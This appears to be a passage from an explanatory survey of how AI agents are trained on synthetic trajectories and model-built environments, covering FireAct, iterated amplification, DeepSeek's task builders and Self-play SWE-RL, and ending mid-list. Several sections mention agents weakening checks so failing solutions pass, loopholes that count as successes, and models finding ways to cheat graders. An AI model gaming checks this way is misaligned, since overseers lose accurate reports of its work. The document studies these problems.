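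Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, came closer to overcoming the disadvantage of a weak teacher. They trained a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, which of its answers were right, and kept only the answers the network rated most reliable. In one test, the teacher scored 4.3% on competition mathematics. Training on the filtered answers raised the score of its student, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% for training on correct answers. Training on the teacher's unfiltered answers raised it to 26.0%, so most of the gain came from practice that needed only rough guidance.

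The student's existing ability matters in reinforcement learning too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested models with few examples, unreliable rewards, or rewards the models generated themselves. Models whose reasoning steps supported their answers tended to learn skills that carried over to new problems, while others memorised the training problems. A small Llama model that had failed in all three conditions succeeded after more pretraining on relevant text and fine-tuning on worked reasoning.

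A weak grader can therefore train a stronger model if the stronger model already has much of the ability and the grader's errors are not too systematic. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter also needs correct labels from a similar task, and it became less reliable when they moved it between different kinds of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Competition mathematics has plenty of labelled problems, but projects that take an agent months have far fewer known outcomes.

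## FireAct: training a model on the runs of a scaffolded one

AlphaZero's network learned from moves that a search had found with the network's help. Developers can use a scaffold in a similar way to train a language model. If a model acts better inside a scaffold than outside it, they can record what it does there and train a model to do the same with less help.

### How ReAct turns text into actions

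ReAct, a widely used scaffold from 2022, makes a language model work in rounds, much as SWE-agent does. The model writes a *thought*, such as a plan or a conclusion from what it has read, and then an *action* in a fixed format. Ordinary code carries out the action and adds the result to the text as an *observation*. The model then continues the text, still only predicting what comes next, but now with information from the outside world to work from.

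Suppose the question is how old the director of the film *Alien* was when it came out. A short trajectory could look like this:

| Round | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the director and the release date. | Search "Alien film director release date" | Ridley Scott, 25 May 1979 |
| 2 | Now I need his date of birth. | Search "Ridley Scott date of birth" | 30 November 1937 |
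| 3 | His birthday falls after May, so he was 41, not 42. | Answer "41" | |

A model without special training usually needs several worked examples in its prompt to keep to this format. Processing those examples again in every round takes time and money. Even with the examples, the model may call a tool incorrectly or repeat a search that has already failed.

### 500 trajectories from GPT-4

In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) trained models to work in this way without the examples. They had GPT-4 answer HotpotQA questions, which require several linked facts, using a Google search tool that returned one short snippet at a time. They kept 500 trajectories whose final answers matched the known ones, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and several smaller open models on them. The tasks were short, and the trained GPT-3.5 took about three rounds per question.

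On 500 new questions, GPT-3.5 scored 31.4% when prompted with examples and 39.2% after training. Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model, rose from 14.8% to 26.2%. The trained GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, which generated its training data, when GPT-4 answered directly without reasoning or searching first (37.2%), but not when GPT-4 used the ReAct scaffold (42.0%).

Training also cut the average time per question from 9.0 seconds to 2.7, because the prompt no longer contained examples. The cost fell from 0.26 to 0.22 cents, although OpenAI charged eight times as much to run a fine-tuned model.

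To test robustness, Chen and colleagues made the search tool return nothing half of the time. The prompted model lost about a third of its score, while the trained model lost a seventh. When the tool instead returned an unrelated result half of the time, the prompted model lost 28% and the trained model 5%. GPT-4's trajectories included some useless search results and showed GPT-4 responding to them successfully, so the trained model may have learned how to continue after a bad result.

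The method depends on having enough good trajectories. Llama models could not learn the ReAct format from 200. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) repeated the procedure with trajectories from ChatGPT instead of GPT-4. An agent trained on 162 trajectories scored 27.8% on HotpotQA, while an agent with six examples in its prompt scored 32.0%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, 283 trajectories were enough to beat prompting.

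### AgentTuning and unseen tasks

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, tested whether such training carries over to new kinds of task. They collected trajectories, mostly from GPT-4, on six kinds of task, including household chores in a text game, online shopping and database queries. They kept 1,866 trajectories from 35,341 task instructions, nearly all with full marks from the environment. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on unfiltered trajectories gave clearly worse results than training it on filtered ones, both on the kinds of task it had trained on and on new ones.

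They then trained Llama 2 models on a mixture of 20% agent trajectories and 80% ordinary conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows scores on six kinds of task absent from the training data, scaled so that the models in the main comparison average 1. GPT-3.5 scores 1.49 on this scale.

| Training data | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Llama 2's own | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
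| Agent trajectories only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Conversations only | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

For the two smaller models, almost all of the improvement on unseen tasks came from training on the conversations. Training on agent trajectories alone made these models worse. Only the largest model gained much from adding trajectories to the conversations.

In an analysis of errors, Llama 2 often failed before training by repeating itself or choosing an action that did not exist, and it made far fewer of these mistakes afterward. FireAct concludes that Llama 2 already had some ability to act and that training activated it.

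The models used in FireAct and AgentTuning are several generations old, but developers still follow the same steps. They generate trajectories, filter them and train on the ones they keep, now with much more data and longer tasks.

### Repeating the step

The procedure can in principle form a loop. A developer puts a scaffold around model M, trains a new model M′ to match the scaffolded system, and then puts a scaffold around M′. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed such a loop, called *iterated amplification*, before language models could act as agents.

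The scaffold here is a person who breaks a question into smaller ones, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers. For example, a person comparing two plans for a transit system could ask separate copies about costs, risks and likely passengers, so no copy has to plan the whole comparison. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps. In the next round, its copies can handle larger subquestions.

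One of their experiments used a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another. The model had to say where an item ends up after k applications of the rule. The scaffold splits this task in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

It can look up σ(x), so it can work out σ²(x) without the model. Once the model has learned to give σ²(x) in one step, two calls to it produce σ⁴(x), and after another round of training, two calls produce σ⁸(x). Across this and four other puzzles, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. A hand-written program stood in for the person, so the experiments did not test whether people can divide real tasks this way.

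If q measures performance and S(M) is the scaffolded model, the gain from one round is

q(M′) − q(M) = [q(S(M)) − q(M)] − [q(S(M)) − q(M′)].

The first bracket is what the scaffold adds, and the second is what the student fails to learn. If a model scores 30, its scaffolded version 40 and the student 37, the brackets are ten and three, so the round gains seven points. Christiano and colleagues note that the scaffold doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do even slightly better than one, the student still has something to learn from them.

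The gains continue only if the scaffold still helps after the model has learned from the last one. The training tasks must also include the smaller questions that the scaffold uses, or the model will answer those badly. Finally, errors must stay rare. If the model gives σ²(x) correctly 95% of the time and each doubling only combines two earlier answers, accuracy falls to about 90% for σ⁴(x) and 44% for σ³²(x). Enough training on the easy questions prevents this, because the model then answers almost all of them correctly before the harder ones depend on them.

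Iterated amplification has no outside score to correct errors, unlike expert iteration in games. Its standard for a good answer is whatever the person produces by splitting the question into parts and combining the answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore considers a version in which the amplified system also inspects the model from time to time during training.

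FireAct and AgentTuning ran only one round, mostly with a stronger model as the teacher, so they did not test the loop. They also left most of the scaffold in place. FireAct's trained models no longer needed examples in their prompts, but the models from both projects still needed code to carry out their actions and return the results.

### Simulated users and tools

FireAct could use a real search engine and questions with known answers. But a company that wants an agent to handle refunds can't let it practise on real customers, so developers have models play the other roles. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on an open model with a trillion parameters, describes a large pipeline that synthesises agent data using simulated tools, simulated users and judges. The model then goes through reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments.

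*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and other leading models rely on such data to train agents but publish neither the datasets nor detailed recipes. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which parts of a pipeline matter most.

*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes the roles in more detail. One model plays a user with a given personality, who may be impatient or push back. The agent replies and calls tools. Another model invents each tool's response, and a judge scores the finished conversation from 0 to 10 on eight criteria. A separate record of the simulated world keeps the invented responses consistent. If the agent cancels an order, a later search must show it as cancelled.

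Models can learn a good deal from simulated conversations without reinforcement learning. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports that training only on its simulated data gave a score of 60 on τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers. But a simulated tool may accept a request that the real one would reject, and a judge that sees only the conversation may miss the error.

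### Trajectories from documents and finished programs

A model can also write a trajectory without an agent taking any actions, even simulated ones. In *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) observed that ordinary web pages often describe procedures, such as how to claim back hospital costs. About 14% of the roughly 250,000 passages they sampled contained explicit steps. For each suitable passage, a model listed the steps and invented tools for them. GLM-4.6, a large open model, then wrote the entire conversation at once, including the user's requests, the agent's actions and the tools' responses. Another pass made the conversation harder by adding ambiguous requests and longer chains of actions.

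Fixed rules checked that every call matched its tool's definition. A judging model then removed conversations in which the agent used details nobody had given it. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 10,000 of these trajectories. Its score on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of tool use, rose from 28.4% to 44.9%, while GPT-4.1 scored 38.9%. The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to turn passages directly into trajectories, and report that its data was as good as the full pipeline's. A much smaller model could therefore do the builder's work after learning from a larger one.

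*Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from about 300,000 finished code repositories. A repository contains the final program but not the planning that led to it. A model invented that history by playing a main agent, which plans the project, and sub-agents, which each write one file. In a small example, the main agent decides that a calculator needs a file of arithmetic functions before the program that uses them. A sub-agent then reads the first file to write the second.

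To limit made-up content, the researchers replaced the contents of every file that the agents read or wrote with the real code from the finished repository. They also improved the thoughts by generating alternatives and keeping one only if it made the real code easier to predict. Their aim was to find the thought z that maximises log p(x | z), where x is the real code.

This process also distils a team of agents into a single model. The researchers inserted each sub-agent's work at the point where the main agent had called it, to make one continuous document. They trained Llama-3-8B to predict the thoughts and actions in these documents, but not the tools' responses, so one model learned to do both the planning and the writing.

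The gains over training on the raw code were small on long-document tests. With about 32,000 tokens of text, the score rose from 83.2 to 84.4 on one benchmark and from 61.0 to 62.7 on another. At about 65,000 tokens, a model trained on trajectories without the improved thoughts scored 58.1 on the first benchmark, compared with 61.0 for one trained on raw code. The paper also reports gains in coding and agent tasks.

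### Which steps to copy

A trajectory can succeed and still teach a bad habit. Suppose the model that generates the data knows an order number that the customer never mentioned. It uses the number, the tool accepts it, and the task succeeds. A student that imitates this step learns to make up order numbers. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Gym*, therefore decide separately for each action whether to train on it:

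mₜ = R × W × eₜ × vₜ.

Each term is 0 or 1. R is 1 if the whole task succeeded, W if the required steps happened in the right order, eₜ if action t ran without an error, and vₜ if the agent had already seen the information it used. The student imitates only actions with mₜ = 1. A rejected action stays in the text with its error message, so the student learns to recover from the mistake without learning to make it.

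Recoveries from errors are rare in ordinary data. In a pool of 34,772 checked trajectories, only 10% contained a usable decision after a real error, and 41% contained at most two decisions worth copying. Hu and colleagues generated extra tasks to fill such gaps, then trained five Qwen3 models on between 11,600 and 19,900 trajectories each. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on τ²-bench rose from 19% to 69%, and the largest model's rose from 28% to 84%, close to GPT-5.2's 85%. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

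### Habits or planning

Much of what student models learn is format and habit. The Llama models in AgentTuning stopped repeating themselves and choosing impossible actions, which helps with almost any tool but does not require better planning. FireAct is further evidence that what student models learn can be narrow. Training GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA raised its score on Bamboogle, another set of multi-step questions, from 40.8% to 44.0%, but hardly helped with yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

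Some habits look more like planning. Chen and colleagues added a few trajectories to the training data in which GPT-4 had paused to reconsider its approach. In one example, a model trained without them kept searching for events "during the Libyan Civil War" and found nothing useful, while a model trained with them changed the search to "during his rule" and found the answer. Yet these trajectories lowered GPT-3.5's average score from 39.4% to 38.8%. Adding examples of answering without a search raised it to 41.0%. Choosing the best approach for each question would have given 52.0%, so the trained models had learned several approaches but were not very good at choosing between them.

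Xu and colleagues' test on τ²-bench is the strongest evidence that planning still works when the tools change, because their training data did not come from the benchmark's airline and shop environments. Qwen3-32B improved from 43.2% to 55.5% on shop tasks and from 21.0% to 35.5% on airline tasks. A model trained on data made for those environments scored 48.0% on shop tasks and 38.0% on airline tasks. The 8-billion-parameter version scored only 22.0% on airline tasks, compared with 35.5% for its specialised counterpart. As in AgentTuning, the larger model carried more of its training over to unfamiliar tasks.

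Trajectory2Gym's larger gains are weaker evidence of transfer because it builds its trajectories in the tools' native environments, and because an airline test in an older version of the benchmark used tasks from training. All these tests are also fairly short conversations with well-defined tools, so they do not show that a student can keep to a plan over days of work.

### Going beyond the teacher

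Training a model only to copy does not directly reward it for doing better than what it copies. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was trained to copy. Experiments on subliminal learning show that a student model can also pick up unwanted traits from its teacher's data.

Filtering weakens the limit, because the student copies only the teacher's successes, which are better than its average attempt. The 7-billion-parameter model in AgentTuning completed 84% of household tasks, compared with GPT-4's 78%, a difference of only three tasks out of 50. But filtering can't add solutions that the teacher never finds. Li and colleagues add that a fixed dataset doesn't become harder as the student improves. They describe a shift from imitating teachers towards reinforcement learning for agents.

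*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, combines the two. Its model searches the web, reads pages, runs code and writes reports. It has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token. Before the usual post-training, the developers added *agentic mid-training*, in which the model learned to predict the next token in large amounts of synthetic agent data. The data included questions, plans, reasoning about search results and choices between possible actions. Models wrote plans for questions built from known facts, and the developers used those facts to reject poor plans. The later part of this stage included sequences of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, mixed with a little ordinary text to preserve the model's general abilities.

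The developers next fine-tuned the model on trajectories from strong open models, again filtering them first. According to the report, imitation alone tends to produce "mimicry without exploration". They therefore added reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They removed questions that the model always or never solved, and replaced those it had mastered with harder ones.

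The questions came from an automatic builder. It collects linked facts from the web, forms a question with a known answer, and then makes the clues less specific. For example, "a film by Ridley Scott" might become "a film by a director born in the 1930s". Because the builder starts from the answer that the agent has to find, it can set questions that would be hard for the builder itself to solve.

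The reward rose steadily during reinforcement learning. The finished model scored 43.4 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the other open models in the comparison, scored 30.0, and OpenAI's o3 scored 49.7. The model therefore probably surpassed its open teachers on this test. But mid-training also contributed, and the developers averaged the weights of several versions at the end, so the lead does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 provides cleaner evidence, since its mathematics score rose clearly when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning.

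A new scaffold called "Heavy Mode" then improved the trained model further. Several copies of the model research the same question separately and each write a short report, and a model combines the reports into one answer. This raised the BrowseComp score from 43.4 to 58.3. As in iterated amplification, another round of training could try to teach the model to reach the higher score without the scaffold. The model's developers expect such a cycle, in which each trained agent generates better data for the next.

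Reinforcement learning also made the project depend more on its environment. Slow or failing search services made it hard to tell a bad decision from a broken tool. The developers stored earlier results, retried failed calls and switched to backup services. For quick experiments, they built an offline copy of Wikipedia with its own search tools and questions. They concluded that good data and a stable environment mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm.

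## DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4.1-Flash: models that build training environments

Agents need harder practice tasks as they improve, but writing environments by hand is slow. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), describes how agents prepared most of the roughly 85,000 tasks on which the model practised tool use.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Prompts |
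|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real repositories | Taken from existing sources |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real code notebook | Taken from existing sources |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Built by a model | Written by a model |

Only the general tasks, about 5% of the total, took place in environments that a model had built from scratch.

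### Writing a task together with its solution

To build a general environment, an agent starts with a category, such as travel planning, and an isolated computer with a command line and a search tool. It then works as follows:

1. It finds or generates relevant data and stores the data in a database.
2. It writes a set of tools as small programs, such as one that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It writes a simple task, a program that solves the task and a program that checks the answer. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises either program until the solution passes.
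4. It makes the task harder step by step, updating both programs each time and adding tools if the existing ones are no longer enough.

The solution program can call the tools and do calculations, but it can't read the database directly, so an agent with only the tools could solve the task too.

The solution can pass the check even when both programs are wrong. Suppose the request asks for at least one highly rated restaurant, but the agent writes both programs as if every restaurant had to be highly rated. Its solution passes, while a correct plan from another agent fails. The agent can also make a failing solution pass by weakening the check.

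DeepSeek then trained V3.2 on the resulting tasks and kept those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. The filter removes impossible tasks, but it also removes some hard ones, because a model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts. It also doesn't catch tasks with loopholes, since an attempt that exploits a loophole counts as a success.

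### Planning a trip

In an example from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a user wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou, without visiting any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction twice. The rules for the second day depend on the hotel's price, and are looser for cheaper hotels. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan.

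Suppose each city has 10 hotels, 20 restaurants and 10 attractions. Once the cities are chosen, there are 38,000 ways to pick a hotel, two restaurants and an attraction for one day, and about 55 trillion ways to fill three days. To check a finished plan, a program only has to confirm that its 12 places are in the right cities, that none appears twice, and that the second day meets the budget rule for its hotel.

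The task is easier than the number of combinations suggests, because most of the rules apply to one day at a time and choosing a cheap hotel for the second day removes most of the budget limits. But an agent still has to find prices and ratings through many separate tool calls, keep track of them, and submit a complete plan without a mistake, all of which longer tasks also require.

### Repositories and search questions

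For the software tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of GitHub issues (bug reports or requests for changes) and the code changes that resolved them. It used fixed rules and a language model to keep only the pairs that had a reasonable description, a related fix and tests. An agent running on V3.2 then installed the software each project needed and got the project's tests running.

DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail. If the fix breaks a passing test, the agent may have installed the wrong version of a dependency. The accepted environments cover at least eight programming languages.

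The training signal came from issues, fixes and tests that people had already written, and the agent's job was to make the fixes and tests run. The acceptance test shows that the human fix passes, but not that every other correct fix would. For instance, a test may require a function name that the issue never mentions.

For search tasks, an agent picked an obscure subject from web pages, explored it with search tools, and wrote a question with an answer. Several differently configured agents then tried to answer the question, and a checking agent verified all the answers with its own searches. DeepSeek kept a question only if the checking agent confirmed the original answer and found all the others wrong. This selects hard questions but relies heavily on the checking agent, because an original answer that no other agent reached may be wrong.

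### Tasks that the builder mostly fails

DeepSeek tested several models on 50 of the general tasks. One was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an earlier experimental version of V3.2 that built the tasks, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved within one, two or four attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 18% | 26% |
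| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 62% | 75% | 82% |

With only 50 tasks, the 12% figure has a margin of error of about nine points, but the builder clearly failed most of the tasks at the first attempt. It could still build them because building is easier in some ways than solving. The builder can see the database, starts from a simple version whose solution it knows, and can revise its programs repeatedly. GPT-5 solved 82% of the tasks, which suggests that most are sound and that the builder's failures were not due to faulty tasks.

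In a second test, DeepSeek started with a version of V3.2 that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning and trained it with reinforcement learning on the synthetic general tasks alone. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, two other tests of tool use. Its training had not included the environments or tools from any of the three. V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning in agent tasks covered only code and search, did not show these gains. V3.2-Exp also differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the variety of the environments mattered.

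This is direct evidence that a model can build training environments that make a closely related successor better at unfamiliar tasks. The builder was quite agentic. It searched, programmed and corrected its work over many steps, although people had designed the procedure it followed. The training signal came from programs the builder wrote to check solutions.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* omits details that would help readers judge the method. It plots the gains from the second test but doesn't give the figures, and it gives the number of tasks before filtering only as "thousands". It also doesn't report how often the checking programs were wrong, or how the tasks compare with ones written by people.

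### Separate builders, solvers and inspectors

By September 2026, DeepSeek had divided the work among more agents. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new post-training algorithm and attributes essentially all of the post-training gains to better tasks and environments.

To build a coding task, one agent first checks whether a project can run in an isolated container and whether a program could verify changes to it. The agent then picks a starting point in the project's history, devises complex changes, and lists what the tests should cover. Another agent prepares the container, the tests and the task description, and removes anything that would reveal the solution. Several other agents then attempt the task.

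An inspecting agent then checks the environment and the attempts for setup problems, factual errors, tests that don't match the description, and ways to pass without doing the work. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task, and the task goes through the checks again. The repair agent also adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard.

Attempts by other agents can expose faults that the builder would miss. For example, a task might ask for a program that exports a report without specifying a filename, while the tests check for "summary.csv". The builder knows the name, so its own solution passes. Another agent names the file "report.csv" and fails, but the inspector can see that this agent did what the description asked. The inspector may still miss a fault if it shares the builder's assumptions, just as one verifier can miss the same error in a proof each time it reads it.

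Models also supplied more of the training signal for V4.1-Flash than in V3.2's software tasks, where people wrote the tests. Agents invent the change to be made and decide what counts as success. Running the tests shows whether a program passes them, but not whether they check for the right things.

DeepSeek also trained the model to build better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness. Whenever a task appears in a new training run, the new attempts at it provide evidence for rechecking its quality. DeepSeek still describes the model's ability to construct its own tasks as far from perfect.

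People still influence which tasks the agents build. Employees and outside partners use the latest model in their work and can choose to share their sessions. DeepSeek selects coding sessions that were complex or went badly. For other work, it copies the interfaces of the business software people used, then recreates situations where employees reported that the model failed. For example, if the model entered an invoice twice after a system timed out, its successor could train on a simulated system that times out the same way.

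V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, compared with 54.4% for its predecessor V4-Flash and 74.0% for Claude Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder set of command-line tasks, V4.1-Flash scored 31.2%, compared with 7.0% for V4-Flash and 51.8% for Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek ran these comparisons itself. They don't isolate the effect of the new tasks, because V4.1-Flash is also almost twice as large as V4-Flash, DeepSeek had improved its selection of pretraining text, and the last stage of training distilled more than 40 teacher models into V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* doesn't say how many tasks the agents built or test what each check contributed.

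### Environments that a model simulates

DeepSeek's agents write environments as code. A language model can also act as the environment by reading each action and writing what would happen next, as some tool-imitating models do. Li and colleagues call the first approach symbolic synthesis and the second neural synthesis. Code gives predictable results that fixed rules can check, but somebody has to program every possible response. A model acting as the environment can respond to almost any action, but its responses may be wrong.

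The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* describes a test of how accurately models simulate five text environments. In a game of household chores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state correctly 77% of the time after seeing three examples. Two much smaller models exceeded 99% after fine-tuning on records of the real game. They reached about 98.6% in a simulated science laboratory but only about 70% in a set of text adventures.

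Small error rates matter in long tasks. If errors are independent, a simulator that is right 99% of the time gets 50 steps in a row right only about 61% of the time. A simulator that is right 77% of the time gets ten in a row right only about 7% of the time. Not every error spoils a task, so the researchers also tested whether plans made in the simulation worked in the real environment. In structured environments, these plans succeeded more than 90% as often as plans made in the real one. For an online shop, this ratio averaged about 70% and was much lower for weaker agents. It rose to nearly 100% when the simulation started from real observations.

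One explanation for the shop result is that a simulator has no access to the real shop's inventory. It can make up a plausible $40 red jacket, and an agent can learn to buy it, but the real shop may not sell one. Real observations supply some of the missing facts. The fine-tuned simulators also needed records from the real environments. Structured environments required about 20,000, and simulation of the shop was still improving at 70,000. Such a simulator can therefore extend an existing environment more easily than it can replace a missing one.

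Wrong feedback also affects rewards. *ASTRA* (January 2026) argues that environments without fixed rules are too unreliable for reinforcement learning over many steps. Its method breaks a question into smaller questions with known answers and turns these steps into environments that run as code. When a tool's documentation is available but the tool is not, it still uses a simulator to generate examples for the agent to imitate. The simulator makes 20% of the calls in these examples fail so that the agent also sees unreliable tools.

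Simulators have an advantage in adapting to the agent. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained one language model to generate tasks for another. With p̂ as the share of attempts that succeeded, the task generator's reward was

R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²),

where β sets how quickly the reward falls as the solve rate moves away from 50%. Guo and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the strength of the learning signal from a task with solve rate p is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a solve rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. A task that barely passes V3.2's filter therefore gives about a twenty-fifth of the maximum signal per attempt, although it becomes more useful as the agent improves.

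The method improved an agent with 7 billion parameters by up to 40.3% across five benchmarks. On one of them, it also outperformed training on a fixed dataset from Gemini 2.5 Pro that was 3.3 times as large. But the reward depends only on the solve rate, so a question with an arbitrary answer would earn the full reward if half of the attempts happened to match it. A separate check has to establish that the tasks make sense. The training of V4.1-Flash's task builder rewards correctness as well as difficulty.

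### How much faulty tasks matter

According to Li and colleagues, researchers have good methods for testing whether environments work correctly, but have done much less to measure how diverse, complex and realistic the environments are. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), a study of office work, gives unusually detailed figures on faults. The team built 112,686 tasks covering 612 occupations, and each task has a request and usually some files.

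In one example, an agent has to choose a supplier of shipping cartons, but the files omit one supplier's freight charge of $0.15 per carton. A model that attempts the task finds the omission, and another model adds the charge but leaves the comparison to the agent. A further check ensures that the repair hasn't removed the difficult part of the task.

Zeng and colleagues compared three ways of building 5,000 tasks. The first planned each task file by file. The second also mapped which facts each calculation needed and where an agent would find them. The third added repairs. For each set, the table shows the share of tasks with some common faults and the rating of a model trained on demonstrations from that set.

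| | Planned by file | With a map of facts | With map and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files contradict each other | 32.8% | 25.7% | 4.8% |
| A required result can't be derived | 24.9% | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| The task can't be carried out | 10.8% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| The request is too vague | 7.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| The answer leaks or has a shortcut | 1.9% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Rating of the trained model | 1245 | 1293 | 1326 |

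The map made leaks more common, perhaps because a builder that knows every step is more likely to reveal one in the request. The fault rates measured after repair may be too low, because a model diagnosed the faults and the repairs targeted the faults it reported. The ratings come from GDPval, a separate test of professional work, and show a smaller but real benefit. A lead of 81 points means winning about 61% of comparisons.

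Even the set with the most faults raised the model's rating from 879 to 1245, so imperfect tasks can still be very useful for imitation. A capable teacher can often work around a missing file, and the student learns from how it does so. The choice of teacher mattered more than the repairs. On the same 30,000 tasks, demonstrations from GLM-5.3 led to a rating 235 points higher than those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best student reached 1612, below GLM-5.3's 1646.

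*NexForge* (Zhao, Lei et al., 2026) went further and used no task-specific checkers. Its agents, running on GPT-5.5, researched what a type of work involves and built matching tasks. A teacher model then attempted each task, and even unfinished attempts could enter the training set if they contained useful reasoning or recovery from errors. Training on 3,600 command-line tasks raised a Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 22.5% to 52.0%. Training on 43,200 tasks raised it to 58.4%, so most of the gain came from the first few thousand.

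Both projects trained models only by imitation, so neither shows how much faulty tasks would matter in reinforcement learning. Experiments on reward hacking show what models can learn from tasks they can exploit.

### Prices and the work left to people

In early 2026, people in the industry told Barber and Denain that a task usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software work. A copy of an ordinary website cost about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a product like Slack could cost around $300,000. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Specialised start-ups and older data-labelling companies sell environments, and AI developers also build their own.

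At $200 to $2,000 each, V3.2's 4,417 general tasks would have cost between about $0.9 million and $8.8 million. SWE-smith's software tasks cost less than three cents each to generate. But these figures leave out the computing time that faulty tasks waste. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. If a tenth of a developer's tasks were useless, the wasted computing would come to $240 per task, averaged over all tasks, which is more than the $200 price of the cheapest commissioned tasks.

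This helps explain why the interviewees said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality during rapid growth. They said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, including making sure contractors did not hand it to a language model. One researcher complained that many copied websites were useless because they were AI-generated and full of bugs. Several interviewees said graders needed many rounds of revision before models stopped finding ways to cheat.

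DeepSeek's inspecting and repair agents automate part of this work. The interviewees thought that designing good tasks depended less on machine learning expertise than on knowledge of a field, skill in prompting, and a sense of how people use software. For V4.1-Flash, failure reports from employees supply some of that knowledge, but the agents have no comparable source for work that nobody yet gives to a model.

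People can also confirm that a task is solvable when no model can solve it yet. If every model attempt fails, another expert can try the task without seeing the solution, and if the expert succeeds, the developer can keep the task for later. V3.2's filter discards tasks that the model never solves, so its training set contains only problems that the current model can sometimes solve.

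## Self-play SWE-RL: a model that sets itself software bugs

In Self-play SWE-RL, one model keeps breaking real software and repairing it, so new tasks appear throughout training instead of coming from a fixed set. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed the method, mainly at Meta, and describe it in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*.

Each exercise starts from a code repository inside an isolated container, with its dependencies already installed. Nobody tells the model which programming language the project uses, how to run its tests, or what needs fixing. The same model, with the same weights, introduces a bug under one prompt and repairs one under another. In both roles it can use a command line and a file editor.

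### The files that define a bug

Suppose the repository is a calendar library. The bug writer explores the code, works out how to run the tests, and then removes the leap-year rule from one file and the week-numbering code from another. It submits five files:

- a script that runs a chosen set of tests;
- a list of the test files involved;
- a program that turns the tests' output into a record of passes and failures;
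- the changes to the code that create the bug;
- changes to the tests that delete or weaken some of those that would catch it.

The last file weakens the tests so that they miss the bug, just as real bugs often survive because no existing test catches them. In reverse, the file also serves as the task description, which the solver receives along with the broken code and the weakened tests. In the calendar example, the solver gets the missing leap-year test and has to write code that passes it.

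The original code would still be in the repository's history, so the training program deletes that history before the solver starts. When the solver finishes, the program restores the original test files, so editing the tests doesn't help. The solver earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

### Checking the bug and reusing failed repairs

Before a bug reaches the solver, ordinary code checks that:

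- the listed test files existed in the original repository and include all those the bug writer weakened;
- the script and the program that reads its output both work, and enough tests pass on the original code;
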